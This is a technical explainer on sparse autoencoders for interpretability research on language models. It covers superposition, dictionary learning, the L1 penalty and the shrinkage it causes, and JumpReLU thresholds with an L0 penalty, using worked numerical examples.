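# Sparse autoencoders: recovering single-meaning features from neural activations with L1 and JumpReLU penalties

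## What superposition hides and what a sparse autoencoder tries to recover

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few features from a long list, and researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning a person can understand. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs by analyzing its inner workings. Most later work follows the pattern of two 2023 papers. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method at the AI company Anthropic to a language model with a single layer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

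### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. It also carries one vector per token, called the residual stream, through the whole model. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back.

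Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP multiplies the vector it reads by a matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. In the model of Bricken and colleagues, the function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's outputs are the values of the MLP's neurons. That model's MLP has 512 neurons, so its activation for each token is a list of 512 numbers.

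Reading such an activation one neuron at a time works only if each neuron responds to one thing, so that a researcher can label it. Some neurons do, and are called monosemantic, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the image classifier Inception v1, for example, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues later described a neuron in their model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher can't tell from a high value on that neuron whether the model is processing a bibliography or a conversation, so any explanation of the model's behaviour that relies on the neuron is uncertain too.

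The case for interpreting single coordinates is even weaker in the residual stream. If we rotate all the residual vectors and apply the opposite rotation to the weights that read them, the model computes the same function, even though every coordinate now holds a different mixture. The MLP's neurons are special in at least one way, because the ReLU acts on each of them separately.

### More directions than dimensions

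*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered a two-part explanation for polysemantic neurons, and most work on sparse autoencoders starts from it.

The first is an assumption about what a feature is. A feature here means a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Korean", and the assumption is that the model represents it as a direction in the space of activations. How far the activation reaches along that direction gives the feature's strength. When several features are present, their contributions add up:

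$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

where $x$ is the activation, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength. The classic evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also a plausibility argument: a network does most of its work by matrix multiplication, and a direction is what a matrix can read most cheaply.

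The second part is the superposition hypothesis itself. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model would benefit from more features than that, it can store them along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, because reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. With thousands of directions spread over 512 axes, a typical neuron will contribute to many of them, which would produce neurons like the one that fires on citations and Korean.

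An example with three features in two dimensions shows how superposition can work. We give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two directions, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read the features back, we take the dot product of the activation with each direction and apply a ReLU.

| True strengths | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
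| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and recovery is exact. When two are active, each cancels half of the other, and the readout underestimates both. When all three are active, their directions sum to zero, and the activation is the same as when none are active. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no decoder can tell whether all three features are active or none are.

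How well the arrangement works depends on how often features fire together. Suppose each of the three fires independently on 1% of tokens. Among the tokens where at least one fires, two or more fire together about 1% of the time. If each fired on half of all tokens, the figure would be 57%, and the third feature would hardly be worth storing. In this literature, sparsity means that almost every feature is off on any given token.

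Recovering the features depends as much on the ReLU as on their rarity. Shi and colleagues analyze an even smaller case, in which two features point in opposite directions along a single line and each is on with probability $p$. Reading with a ReLU recovers $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or 99% when $p$ is 0.01. The best linear readout recovers half of it, however rare the features are.

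Elhage and colleagues showed that networks learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained tiny networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Given five features, two dimensions and dense data, a network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. An otherwise identical network with no ReLU on its output never stored more features than it had dimensions.

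These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition, because they can arise without it. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere. The assumption that each feature has one direction also has known exceptions. Shi and colleagues cite quantities that language models represent along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions. Nobody has established how common these exceptions are. A method that looks for single directions will find them whether or not the assumption holds, so the assumption needs to be checked throughout.

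### Why a sparse answer can be found at all

If the hypothesis is right, recovering the features means working out thousands of strengths from 512 numbers. With more unknowns than measurements, there are infinitely many solutions. In the triangle, adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the activation, so strengths of 1, 0, 0 and of 1.7, 0.7, 0.7 produce the same two numbers. But if strengths cannot be negative, only one of the solutions has a single nonzero entry, so someone who knows in advance that the answer is sparse can pick it out.

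Compressed sensing is the study of when a list of mostly zeros can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) shows that an unknown list of $N$ numbers can be recovered exactly, with very high probability, from $K$ random weighted sums of them, where $K$ is much smaller than $N$, if the number of nonzero entries is below a constant times $K/\log N$. The method chooses, from all lists that fit the measurements, the one with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values. Directly minimising the L0 norm, which is the number of nonzero entries, is far harder. Because $N$ enters the bound only through its logarithm, the number of dimensions needed depends mainly on how many features are active at once, and the number of possible features can be enormous.

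Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known, but nobody knows them for a language model, so a researcher has to learn the directions and the strengths together from many activations. This harder problem is called dictionary learning, and it came out of neuroscience. Olshausen and Field's 1996 letter to *Nature*, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described small patches of photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. They minimized the sum of two terms, one for reconstruction error and one that penalized spreading the weight over many patterns. For each patch they solved for the best weights, then adjusted the patterns to reduce the sum further. On artificial images built from known components, the procedure found the components, including overlapping ones. On photographs, it found small oriented edges much like those that cells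 in the visual cortex respond to.

The follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), covers the case relevant here, where there are more patterns than dimensions. Overlapping patterns can then account for the same input, and the sparsity term selects only those needed. As a result, the weights are no longer a linear function of the image, as in the one-line example above.

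Solving a new optimisation problem for every input is slow. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge instead trained a one-layer network to estimate the feature strengths in a single step, which they described in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, combined about five at a time to make synthetic activations, and trained the network on these with an L1 penalty. The directions it learned closely matched the true ones, which surprised them because they had half expected it to reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. The results on the MLP activations of a small language model were much less clear, and differed enough from those on the synthetic data that they did not say whether they had found the model's features. Every test of a sparse autoencoder on a language model has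 to work around the lack of a list of true directions to check against.

### The autoencoder itself

The network has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of non-negative numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$. In the version of Bricken and colleagues:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

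$W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 in activation space. Each entry of the list $f(x)$ is a latent, and latent $i$ fires on a token when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The set of all the $d_i$ is the dictionary. The number of latents that fire on a token is that token's L0, which papers usually report as an average over many tokens. (Both papers of 2023 call the latents "features". Keeping the words apart leaves open whether a given latent matches anything that the model represents.)

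Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler design in which the encoder and decoder share one matrix, so each latent is detected along the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The triangle example is a sparse autoencoder of this kind, with three latents, two dimensions and zero offsets.

The offsets start to matter as directions get crowded. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, so a feature firing at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its neighbours. The ReLU doesn't remove these false readings because they are positive. An offset of −0.31 does, but it also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Larger encoder weights can correct this for only one strength at a time.

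Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the same 512 neurons, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096 latents. A large dictionary is not enough by itself. With 1,024 latents, two for each neuron (one for positive values and one for negative), an autoencoder could reproduce any activation perfectly and reveal nothing new. Requiring sparsity rules out this solution, which would need up to 512 latents per token, so training penalizes latent values as well as reconstruction error.

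### Why such a weak encoder?

Better methods exist for finding sparse solutions when the dictionary is known. In the second row of the table, two features fire and the ReLU readout gives 0.5 for each. A solver that looks for the smallest non-negative combination consistent with the activation returns the correct values, 1, 1, 0. The activation therefore contains enough information to recover these values, but a single dot product per latent does not recover them.

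Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods and rejected them for two reasons. The first was scale, since an autoencoder easily handles billions of activations. The second was a concern that iterative solvers are "too strong", meaning that they might recover features that are mathematically present in the activation but that the model cannot extract. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and a language model certainly doesn't do it between one layer and the next. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is a matrix followed by a ReLU, much like the first half of an MLP, so it should find roughly what the model's own layers can find.

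Later work has measured how much this restraint limits recovery. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder of this form cannot recover every sparse code that compressed sensing can. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) attributes this shortfall to the encoder's simplicity and treats closing it as necessary for further progress. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that, with enough dimensions, solvers that work on each sample separately matched the true code almost perfectly, while sparse autoencoders levelled off at 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Giving the trained autoencoder's dictionary to a stronger solver did not close the gap. The weak encoder had apparently caused the autoencoder to learn worse directions, which is a more serious fault than misreading good ones.

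None of this refutes the original argument that a weak encoder is the right tool because the model is weak in the same way. The argument is strong for the model Bricken and colleagues studied, which has one layer. After the MLP there is only a normalisation step and a linear map to the output, so nothing downstream could use a feature that was hard to extract. The argument is weaker for deep models. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse recovery of the kind the solvers use, with the steps spread over layers. A model that did this could pack features more densely than a one-step encoder can separate, though the proof doesn't show that trained models do it. The same paper also offers some support for the one-step encoder. A readout that must work for every possible set of $k$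 active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as $k^2$, but if the directions are random and the readout only has to succeed with high probability on a given set, growth in proportion to $k$ (times a logarithm) is enough. The encoder's weakness should therefore hurt most on unusual combinations of features.

### Why not train the model to be sparse?

Another response to superposition is to build language models without it. Bricken and colleagues considered this the cleanest approach and spent a good deal of time on it. They pushed models towards sparse activations during training, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to fire at a time. That limit eliminates superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic.

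They explain why with a model that has a single neuron. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each has its own correct next token. The model predicts a probability for each token based on whether the neuron fires. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next.

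If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts with certainty when A is present, and the loss is zero. The other three-quarters of the time, it must assign equal probability to three tokens, for a loss of $\ln 3$. The average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, two tokens remain possible whether or not it fires, so the loss is always $\ln 2$, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition.

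The result depends on the four features being equally common. If A made up half of the data and the others a sixth each, the neuron dedicated to A would have the lower loss, about 0.55 against 0.61 for the shared neuron. A neuron that can only be on or off is most useful when it splits the data roughly in half. But real features are rare. Arabic script, one of the features that Bricken and colleagues studied, accounts for 0.13% of their training tokens, so an on-or-off neuron reserved for it would reduce the loss very little. This kind of training should therefore normally produce neurons that respond to several unrelated features.

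A sparse autoencoder partly avoids the problem because it trains on squared reconstruction error instead. Under that loss, a monosemantic solution can do as well as a polysemantic one, or better for some distributions of feature importance. Without this difference, the dictionary might reproduce the polysemanticity it was meant to remove.

Bricken and colleagues' conclusion that the architectural route was fundamentally non-viable now looks too sweeping. Their argument concerns sparse activations, whereas *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, made the weights sparse by forcing the vast majority of them to zero. The circuits for particular tasks, meaning the smallest parts of the network sufficient for each, were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*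 (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But weight-sparse models must be trained from scratch and are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the OpenAI team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also don't directly help interpret the models people already use, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs only stored activations from a finished model.

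## Training a dictionary with an L1 penalty

To collect those activations, researchers choose a layer and a site within it. The site can be the MLP's neurons, the output that the MLP adds to the residual stream, the output of the attention heads (which move information between tokens), or the residual stream itself. They then run a large amount of text through the model, save the activation at that site for each token, and train the autoencoder on the saved vectors. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

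### Preparing the data

Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, through their one-layer model and kept the activations of 250 tokens from each. That gave them 10 billion vectors of 512 numbers, or about 10 terabytes at two bytes per number. They shuffled the vectors before training, because tokens from the same passage share a topic and a language. Without shuffling, a batch of 8,192 activations would come from only about 33 passages.

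Shuffling seems to matter more when the sequences are long. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found it important to shuffle their buffer of a million activations when training on Pythia-2.8B with 2,048-token sequences. Earlier work on a smaller, one-layer model with 128-token sequences had suggested otherwise.

The next step, which the 2023 papers did not describe, is to rescale the activations. If every activation doubles in length, the squared reconstruction error quadruples but the L1 penalty doubles, so the same penalty setting is half as strong relative to the error. Activation lengths differ a lot between models, so Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) multiplies the whole dataset by one constant, chosen so that the average length of an activation is $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is its number of dimensions. For 512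 dimensions that is about 22.6. Using a single constant preserves the features' directions and relative strengths.

### The loss

For each activation $x$, with reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and latent values $f_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty, which needs no absolute values because the latents are never negative. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The Adam optimiser adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the offsets to lower the average loss over each batch, using running averages of each weight's gradient to decide how far to move that weight.

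The ReLU sets negative values to zero but leaves small positive values unchanged, and many of those would make the code dense (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). The L1 penalty works on them because its slope is the same at every positive value. It pushes a latent at 0.01 down as hard as a latent at 10, so if the smaller latent contributes little to the reconstruction, it goes all the way to zero. A penalty on squared values would push less as the latent approached zero, and would leave many latents slightly on.

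The penalty also separates codes that reconstruct an activation equally well. In the triangle from the previous section, strengths of 1, 0, 0 and of 1.7, 0.7, 0.7 gave the same activation. Their L1 penalties are $\lambda$ and $3.1\lambda$, so training favours the first, sparser code.

The L1 penalty is a substitute for a penalty on L0, the number of latents that fire. Penalising L0 directly would be closer to what researchers want, but a tiny change in a weight almost never changes L0, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and an optimiser can't use it to adjust the weights. Most of the problems described later in this section come from the difference between L1 and L0.

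Raising $\lambda$ makes the code sparser and the reconstruction worse. In one of Anthropic's examples, which used a dictionary of 131,072 latents for the MLP of a one-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the average L0 from about 100 to about 20 and increased the normalised squared error from 0.03 to 0.13.

These values of $\lambda$ don't carry over from one codebase to another, even after rescaling, because codebases can sum or average the loss terms differently. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the 512 entries of the activation but sum the L1 penalty over latents, which makes the same $\lambda$ 512 times as strong as in the formula above.

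### The two founding set-ups

The two studies of 2023 used nearly the same loss and differed in almost everything else.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A one-layer transformer of their own | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M |
| Site | 512 MLP neurons | Mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 dimensions) |
| Activations | 8 billion, each used once | 5 to 50 million, used one to three times |
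| Latents per dimension | 1 to 256 | 0.5 to 8 |
| Encoder and decoder | Separate matrices | One shared matrix |

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model as a testbed. A small model probably has fewer features, so a small dictionary that takes little compute to train might cover most of them. They could also train the model on 100 billion tokens, far more than is usual for its size, hoping that long training produces cleaner representations. Because the model is nearly linear after its MLP, they could compute each latent's effect on the output almost exactly.

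They acknowledge that this last advantage is also a weakness. If everything downstream is linear, features are more likely to be linear too, and the results are less likely to hold for deeper models. On this point they rely on Cunningham and colleagues, whose models have several layers.

A dictionary can be trained on MLP activations or on the residual stream. To understand a one-layer model, a researcher has to decompose the MLP's neurons, because the nonlinear computation happens there. Single coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret than single neurons, so a method for finding directions is more useful there.

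Cunningham and colleagues also trained dictionaries on MLP activations, with mixed success. Many latents never fired, and in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to score. That could leave fewer active latents than neurons, when the dictionary was meant to have more. The choice of MLP activations can't be the whole explanation, since Bricken and colleagues trained much larger dictionaries on them. They used far more data, separate encoder and decoder matrices, and a procedure for restarting dead latents, but nobody tested which of these made the difference.

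The gap in data matters most for rare features. A feature present on one token in a million appears 5 to 50 times in the data of Cunningham and colleagues and about 8,000 times in that of Bricken and colleagues, who found latents about that rare. Bricken and colleagues report that more data made their latents subjectively "sharper" and that avoiding repeated data was important, though they say both claims rest on experience rather than controlled comparisons.

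Minimizing the loss may not require billions of activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw their loss curves flatten after just over one billion tokens. But a flat average loss doesn't prove that the dictionary has learned the rarest features, because they contribute almost nothing to the average.

One training run with the smaller set-up took under an hour on a single A40 graphics card, so its users could try many settings. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues estimated that a dictionary with 100 latents per neuron for an MLP of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the original model.

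Bricken and colleagues start the decoder's offset at the geometric median of the data (the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations). On toy problems whose data had an offset, the autoencoder failed unless the encoder first subtracted the decoder's offset from its input. Cunningham and colleagues use no decoder offset, so some latents have to account for whatever all activations share.

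By 2024 Anthropic had dropped the subtraction and was starting all offsets at zero. The encoder's offset can absorb the subtraction, so the change affects how training proceeds but not what the network can compute. The same recipe raises $\lambda$ from zero over the first 5% of training and lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20%.

### One matrix or two

Cunningham and colleagues give three reasons for using tied weights, where the encoder and decoder share one matrix. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as, or very close to, the direction that represents it. Tying also halves the memory needed and gives each latent a single direction. In their experiments, it did not hurt performance on the residual stream but reduced it somewhat on MLP data, where separate matrices also kept more latents alive.

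Separate encoder and decoder matrices can reduce interference between features. If two features have directions 60 degrees apart, their dot product is 0.5. With tied weights, when the first feature fires at strength 1, its own latent reads 1, but the other latent falsely reads 0.5. Turning each encoder direction 30 degrees away from the other feature and lengthening it by about 15% makes each latent read 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other, without changing the decoder directions.

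When there are more features than dimensions, an encoder cannot cancel every false reading this way, but it can cancel the most harmful ones. Bricken and colleagues observed this in three latents that respond to different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The latents have similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions are further apart.

In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda reported the same measurement for a whole dictionary he had trained on another one-layer model. The median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Such a large difference counts strongly against the first argument for tying, at least on MLP activations.

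Researchers later reconsidered tied weights as a possible fix for absorption, in which the latent for a general feature fails to fire where a latent for a more specific feature does. *Broken Latents* notes that tied autoencoders had seemed to solve the problem in toy models, but reports that those trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B still appeared to suffer from it. Tying also failed in toy models when the autoencoder had fewer latents than there were true features, which is probably the case for real models.

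The setup Anthropic described in 2024 is a reasonable compromise. The encoder is initialized as the transpose of the decoder, and the two can then diverge during training.

### Why decoder directions need a fixed length

The loss as written has a loophole. Halve a latent's value on every token and double the length of its decoder direction. The reconstruction is the same and so is the number of latents that fire, but the latent's L1 cost has halved. Nothing stops the optimiser from repeating this until the penalty is close to zero, at which point it no longer encourages sparsity. (In the tied design the same matrix also feeds the encoder, but Cunningham and colleagues normalise it for the same reason.)

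The 2023 papers close the loophole by holding every decoder direction at length 1. Bricken and colleagues at first did this by rescaling the directions after each training step. Rescaling undoes the part of the step that changed the lengths, but Adam's running averages still include that part, so they no longer match the changes that take effect. Removing the component of the gradient along each decoder direction before taking the step gave a small but real reduction in the loss.

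A later fix changes the penalty instead of constraining the decoder. Anthropic weights each latent by the length of its decoder direction:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The penalty now depends on the length of the vector that each latent adds to the reconstruction. Halving $f_i$ and doubling $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$ leaves this length unchanged, so the optimiser can't reduce the penalty that way, and the decoder directions can have any length. After training, multiplying each latent's encoder weights and offset by $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$ and dividing its decoder direction by the same number gives directions of length 1 without changing the reconstructions.

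Anthropic's researchers believed that the weighted penalty was their most important improvement since 2023, although they had changed several things at once and had not tested each separately. With the new recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, even though none had been restarted. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) provide some independent support in *Jumping Ahead*. When they switched to the weighted penalty in a different kind of autoencoder, they too could stop restarting dead latents.

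### Shrinkage

Both versions of the L1 penalty depend on how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires, so the optimiser can always lower the loss by making activations too small.

The simplest case has one feature and one latent. Suppose the feature has strength $a$, and the latent's decoder direction has length 1 and matches the feature's direction exactly. If the latent's value is $f$, the loss is

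$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Its derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2(a - f) + \lambda$. Setting this to zero gives

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $a = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best value is 2.5. The loss there is 2.75 (0.25 from the error plus 2.5 from the penalty), compared with 3 for a perfect reconstruction. The lower value doesn't make the code sparser, because one latent fires in both cases.

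The underestimate is a fixed amount, so weak features lose a larger share of their value. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 3 loses a sixth of its value and a feature of strength 1 loses half. A feature of strength 0.5 or less disappears, because the formula gives zero or a negative number and the best allowed value is zero. Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this result for sparse autoencoders in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. They note that statisticians know it well from the Lasso ("Least Absolute Shrinkage and Selection Operator"), a form of regression with an L1 penalty.

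In this derivation, the best $f$ does not depend on how often the feature appears. If the feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, both terms of the average loss are multiplied by $p$, which does not move the minimum.

A ReLU encoder can produce exactly this underestimate by lowering its offset by $\lambda/2$. But the offset also has to remove false readings, as in the pentagon of the previous section, which increases the underestimate. Suppose the encoder's dot product is 3 when the feature is present and up to 1 when it is absent, because of interference from other features. With an offset of −0.5, the latent returns 2.5 when the feature is present but can still return up to 0.5 when it is absent. An offset of −1 removes every false firing but returns 2 when the feature is present, doubling the underestimate from 0.5 to 1.

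Rajamanoharan and colleagues work through a noisier example. When the feature is absent, the dot product is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A ReLU that starts at 0 measures the feature's strength correctly when it is present, but also fires on half of the tokens where it is absent. Starting the ReLU at 1 reduces these false firings to about 16%, but also subtracts 1 from every value it passes, so the average output when the feature is present falls from 2 to about 1. Doubling the output restores the average but also doubles every deviation from it, so a true 1.5 becomes 1 and a true 2.5 becomes 3.

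A ReLU has a single cut-off that determines both whether a latent fires and the point from which its value is measured, so raising the cut-off to remove false firings also shrinks the correct ones. The L1 penalty adds to this problem because it grows with the size of the activation and so barely penalizes weak false firings. A latent that fires falsely at 0.05 adds a hundredth as much to the penalty as one that fires correctly at 5, though each adds one to L0, the number of active latents. L1 therefore puts too little penalty on the firings that make a dictionary hard to read and too much on the ones that carry the information.

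### How much shrinkage trained autoencoders show

To look for shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each layer of Pythia-70M. With their settings, the one-latent formula predicts that each latent loses about 0.5. The ratio of the reconstruction's length to the original activation's length averaged between 0.84 and 0.89 for the first five layers and 0.995 for the last.

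This ratio overstates shrinkage, because a reconstruction that simply misses some features is also too short. If an autoencoder captures 80% of the squared length of the activations and has no bias at all, its reconstructions will still be only about 89% as long. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that avoids the problem. They ask by what number $\gamma$ one should divide all the reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the activations. The answer is

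$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Missing features don't lower $\gamma$ by themselves, so a value below 1 indicates shrinkage.

"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" reports the relative reconstruction bias, $\gamma$, for many L1 autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma-7B. On the residual stream after layer 20, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 in the runs where most latents stayed alive, so the best correction would have been to scale the reconstructions up by 14% to 29%. Where most latents had died, $\gamma$ was erratic and exceeded 2 in one run. The bias was milder in the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B, where $\gamma$ was mostly between 0.92 and 0.99. For gated autoencoders, which apply the L1 penalty only to the decision about whether a latent fires, $\gamma$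 stayed close to 1 in nearly all well-trained runs.

Shrinkage also grew with the penalty, as the formula predicts, but far less than proportionally. On the attention outputs of the same Gemma layer, $\gamma$ was 0.90 at the weakest penalty, with about 330 latents firing per token, and 0.72 at the strongest, with about 11. The shortfall, $1 - \gamma$, rose less than threefold while the penalty rose ninefold, plausibly because a weak penalty lets many weak latents fire, and each of those loses a large share of its value.

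The prediction about frequency was less accurate. Wright and Sharkey gave each latent its own scaling factor and then trained the factors together with the decoder, with the sparsity penalty switched off. As expected, weaker latents needed more scaling up (a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of strength). But more frequent latents also needed more (0.79 with the logarithm of frequency), which the one-latent formula does not explain. Its derivation ignores the fact that latents in a real dictionary overlap and compete to explain the same activation.

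Correcting shrinkage after training helps only a little, which suggests that shrinkage is not the main harm done by the L1 penalty. The scaling factors alone reduced the squared error by 6% and closed 16% of the gap in perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) between running the model normally and running it on the reconstructions. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. When Wright and Sharkey also trained the encoder, far more latents fired and the sparsity was lost. About three-quarters of the damage to prediction therefore could not be repaired this way.

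Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar result by freezing the directions of an L1 autoencoder on a one-layer model and learning a new scale and offset for the value of each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to a Gated autoencoder with the same number of latents. The rest of the gap must come from the directions, so the L1 penalty had led the autoencoder to learn a worse encoder, a worse dictionary or both.

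They then tested the dictionaries separately by discarding the encoders and using a stronger solver to select the latents. Dictionaries trained with a heavy L1 penalty did poorly even when the solver could use only a few latents per token. The best L1 dictionary, from a run with an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated dictionary, from a run with an L0 of about 20. A weak L1 penalty can thus produce good directions, but the encoder trained alongside them fires about a hundred latents per token, which is a lot for a person to read.

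## The JumpReLU threshold and the L0 penalty

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the ReLU's single cut-off with a separate firing threshold for each latent, and replaced the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty for each latent that fires.

The encoder still takes one dot product per latent and adds an offset. The result is the latent's pre-activation, $z$. A function called JumpReLU then passes it or blocks it:

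$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each latent has its own positive threshold $\theta$, which training adjusts. As $z$ rises past $\theta$, the output jumps from 0 to $\theta$. Above the threshold, the function leaves $z$ unchanged.

The loss for one activation is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

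where $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the token's L0. A latent that fires at 0.05 now costs as much as one that fires at 5.

### Whether a latent fires and how strongly

In the first section's pentagon example, the offset that removed the false readings of 0.31 also cut the true reading from 1 to 0.69. A JumpReLU with any threshold between 0.31 and 1 removes the false readings and leaves the true reading at 1.

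JumpReLU also does better on the noisier example from the previous section. With a threshold of 1, it lets through the same 16% of false readings as a ReLU that starts at 1, but its average output when the feature is present stays at about 2, while the ReLU's falls to about 1.

However, false readings that exceed the threshold come out larger than with a shifted ReLU. If the feature is absent and the reading is 1.1, the shifted ReLU returns 0.1 and the JumpReLU returns 1.1. A threshold also doesn't correct the readings of features that partly cancel each other. When two of the triangle's three features are active, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. A JumpReLU returns either 0.5 or 0, because the encoder still computes a single dot product per latent.

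### What the L0 penalty does to one latent

The simplest example of shrinkage had one feature of strength $a$, one matching latent and no noise. In the same setting, the new loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda$ when the latent fires with value $f$. The penalty no longer depends on $f$, so the loss is smallest at $f = a$, where it equals $\lambda$. If the latent stays off, the loss is $a^2$. Firing therefore gives a lower loss when $a^2 > \lambda$, or $a > \sqrt{\lambda}$.

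With $a = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the latent returns 3, for a loss of 1 instead of 9. If the feature's strength varies from token to token, the threshold that gives the lowest average loss is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is 1. The best values under the two penalties, both with $\lambda = 1$, are:

| True strength | L1 penalty | L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
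| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

The L0 penalty removes the feature of strength 0.8 completely, while the L1 penalty keeps a weak version of it, so the L0 penalty is not better in every row.

The threshold's position depends on tokens whose pre-activations fall near it. If the feature always had a strength of 3, every positive threshold below 3 would give the same loss, so training would not push the threshold toward 1.

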